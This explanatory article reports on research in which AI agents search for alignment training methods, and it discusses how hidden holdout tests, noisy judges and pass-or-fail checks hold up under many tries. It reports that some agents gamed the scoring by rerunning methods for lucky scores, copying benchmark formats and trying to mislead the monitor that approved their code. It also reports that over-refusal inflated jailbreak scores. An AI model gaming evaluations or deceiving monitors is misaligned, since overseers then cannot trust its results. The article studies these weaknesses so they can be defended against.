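As one of two checks on the results, Chen and colleagues kept one benchmark for each failure hidden from the agents, on a part of the system the agents had no permission to read. The top method on the leaderboard beat the untrained model on all ten hidden benchmarks. These benchmarks varied in how closely they resembled the visible ones. The one for power seeking used different games from the same collection, while the one for prompt injection tested the model in a new setting where it uses tools.

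They also used the hidden benchmark to choose among the top methods, so it was no longer an untouched test of the methods they chose. For a fresh test they used Petri, a tool in which one AI model invents scenarios and talks to the model under test, and a judge rates the tested model's worst behaviour from 1 (safe) to 10. Models trained with the chosen methods did better than the untrained models on almost every type of failure and conversation length.

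For two failures, Chen and colleagues also audited methods from lower down the leaderboard:

| Method's place on the leaderboard | Deception, audit score | Prompt injection, audit score |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 7.5 | 8.7 |
| 1st percentile | 8.1 | 7.8 |
| 10th percentile | 7.0 | 5.6 |
| Near the median | 5.4 | 2.5 |
| Winner | 5.7 | 2.1 |

On prompt injection, the search closed 79% of the benchmark gap, and the winner closed 86% of the gap between the untrained model's audit score and a perfect 1. On deception, the figures were 82% and 28%. The two scales measure different things, but the deception benchmarks clearly overstated how well the model would behave in conversation.

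In both cases, the median method already achieved nearly all of the audited improvement. Methods higher on the leaderboard added little or nothing, which resembles the flattening of a gold score. Chen and colleagues are rightly cautious about this, because four methods on two failures are too few to show whether progress had stopped or merely slowed.

In a further experiment, teams of agents each worked with a single benchmark instead of several, and their gains mostly didn't carry over to other benchmarks, even though the test questions were kept secret. One team worked on prompt injection and closed 70.9% of the gap on its benchmark. Its winning method widened the gap by 11.9% on a second benchmark for the same failure and closed only 2.0% on a third. Three more teams each worked on a different benchmark for jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get a model to comply with harmful requests.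 All three raised their own score, but on average their winning methods barely changed the scores on the benchmarks they hadn't worked on.

The jailbreak teams also found that a model can score well by refusing nearly everything, because it then complies with very few harmful requests, much as a classifier can score well by always answering "no tumour". On one benchmark, methods that failed a check for excessive refusals had closed 80.1% of the gap, compared with 28.6% for methods that passed.

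### What the agents did to get a better score

A second AI monitor read the record of every attempt, including the agents' written reasoning, and flagged cheating in 39 of 1,601 (2.4%). In 26 of them, the agent reran the same method, hoping for a higher score by chance. One agent described this as "a lottery on a fixed-quality model". In ten, the agent built training data that copied a benchmark's format, and in eight it tried to mislead the monitor that approved its code. Some attempts involved more than one of these. Only one flagged method reached the top three on its leaderboard, because of a lucky rerun, and none was among the methods that Chen and colleagues reported.

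The most common form of cheating was what a company does when it tests 27 variants and publishes the best one. A fresh test would reveal this kind of cheating, which no rule about training data would catch.

The 2.4% includes only what the monitor detected. Chen and colleagues say that their agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection, and that one that tried harder could tamper with the scoring or pick favourable runs. The monitors and agents were all Claude models, so they may share blind spots.

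### Which controls survive thousands of tries

Automated search makes it cheap to try many methods. Chen and colleagues estimate that an agent costs about $4 an hour, while they paid human researchers $150 an hour. Five agents working for 48 hours cost about $960, not counting the processors, and usually tried more than 150 methods. The same money would pay one researcher for a little over six hours. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their comparison with people is biased, because the agents' result is the best of roughly 150 noisy scores, while the 28 human researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing a score.

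A hidden test that scores only the final winner works equally well after ten tries or ten million. Using it to choose among three finalists adds little bias, at most about 0.85 standard errors on average if they are equally good. The test no longer protects against overfitting if agents see its scores during the search or if the next search reuses it.

*Holdout Best-of-N* (Shah and Li, 2026) applies the same principle to judges whose scores vary from one reading to the next. Suppose a judge scores each answer K times and the developer picks the answer with the highest average. No calculation from those scores alone can give an unbiased estimate of how good such picks are, but one fresh score of the winner can. The developer can also choose with K − 1 of the scores, evaluate with the one left over, and average over every choice of the score to leave out. This estimates the quality of picks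 made with K − 1 scores instead of K, and it is noisier. For two equally good answers with ten scores each, its mean squared error is about 70% larger than that of the winning average. Both methods remove the bias from picking answers with lucky scores, but neither shows whether the judge is right.

Combining judges doesn't keep up with the number of tries. Afrin and Shihab show that when a developer picks the best of K answers, random errors inflate the winner's score by at most

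√(2v ln K)

on average, where v is the variance of the judges' mean error if the errors are normally distributed. For one judge whose errors have a standard deviation of 1, the limit is 2.1 at ten tries. If the judges' errors have a correlation of 0.5, even an unlimited number of judges has a limit of 2.6 at a thousand tries. A larger panel can't make up for a hundredfold increase in tries unless its members make different mistakes. The formula also assumes that the errors stay equally mild throughout the search, which may not be true if an agent learns where the judges go wrong.

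Pass-or-fail checks also weaken with more tries, because a search tends to end up at the edge of what they allow. In the main study, the check on general abilities allowed any drop of less than about 11 to 13 points. Instruction-following scores fell for all ten reported methods, by 9.5 to 12 points for five of them. Any one of these drops could have been due to chance, but it is hard to explain all ten that way.

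The same thing happened in two week-long searches on larger models, where agents worked on ten failures at once. Both winning methods slightly exceeded the limit on refusing harmless requests and passed only because the check allowed for measurement error. On the smaller of the two models, the best method that passed scored 21.6, while the best overall scored 48.0 but failed because it refused too often.

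Monitoring every attempt has a related weakness. A monitor that misses one cheat in twenty would have missed about two among the 1,601 attempts, and would miss about twenty among 16,000. A successful cheat is also likely to end up near the top of the leaderboard, where people can still examine the few finalists closely, however many methods the agents have tried.

In the week-long searches, the agents were trying to raise a score that came from Petri. Claude Sonnet 5 had the same goal when it tried more than 50 sets of training data on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. The model trained on the best set reached an alignment score of 65%, compared with 72% for the released model. Inventing new scenarios for each audit makes the test hard to memorise, but an agent can still learn what the auditor tends to ask and what the judge tends to overlook. Confirming the 65% would require a different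 audit that the agent had not been trying to score well on.
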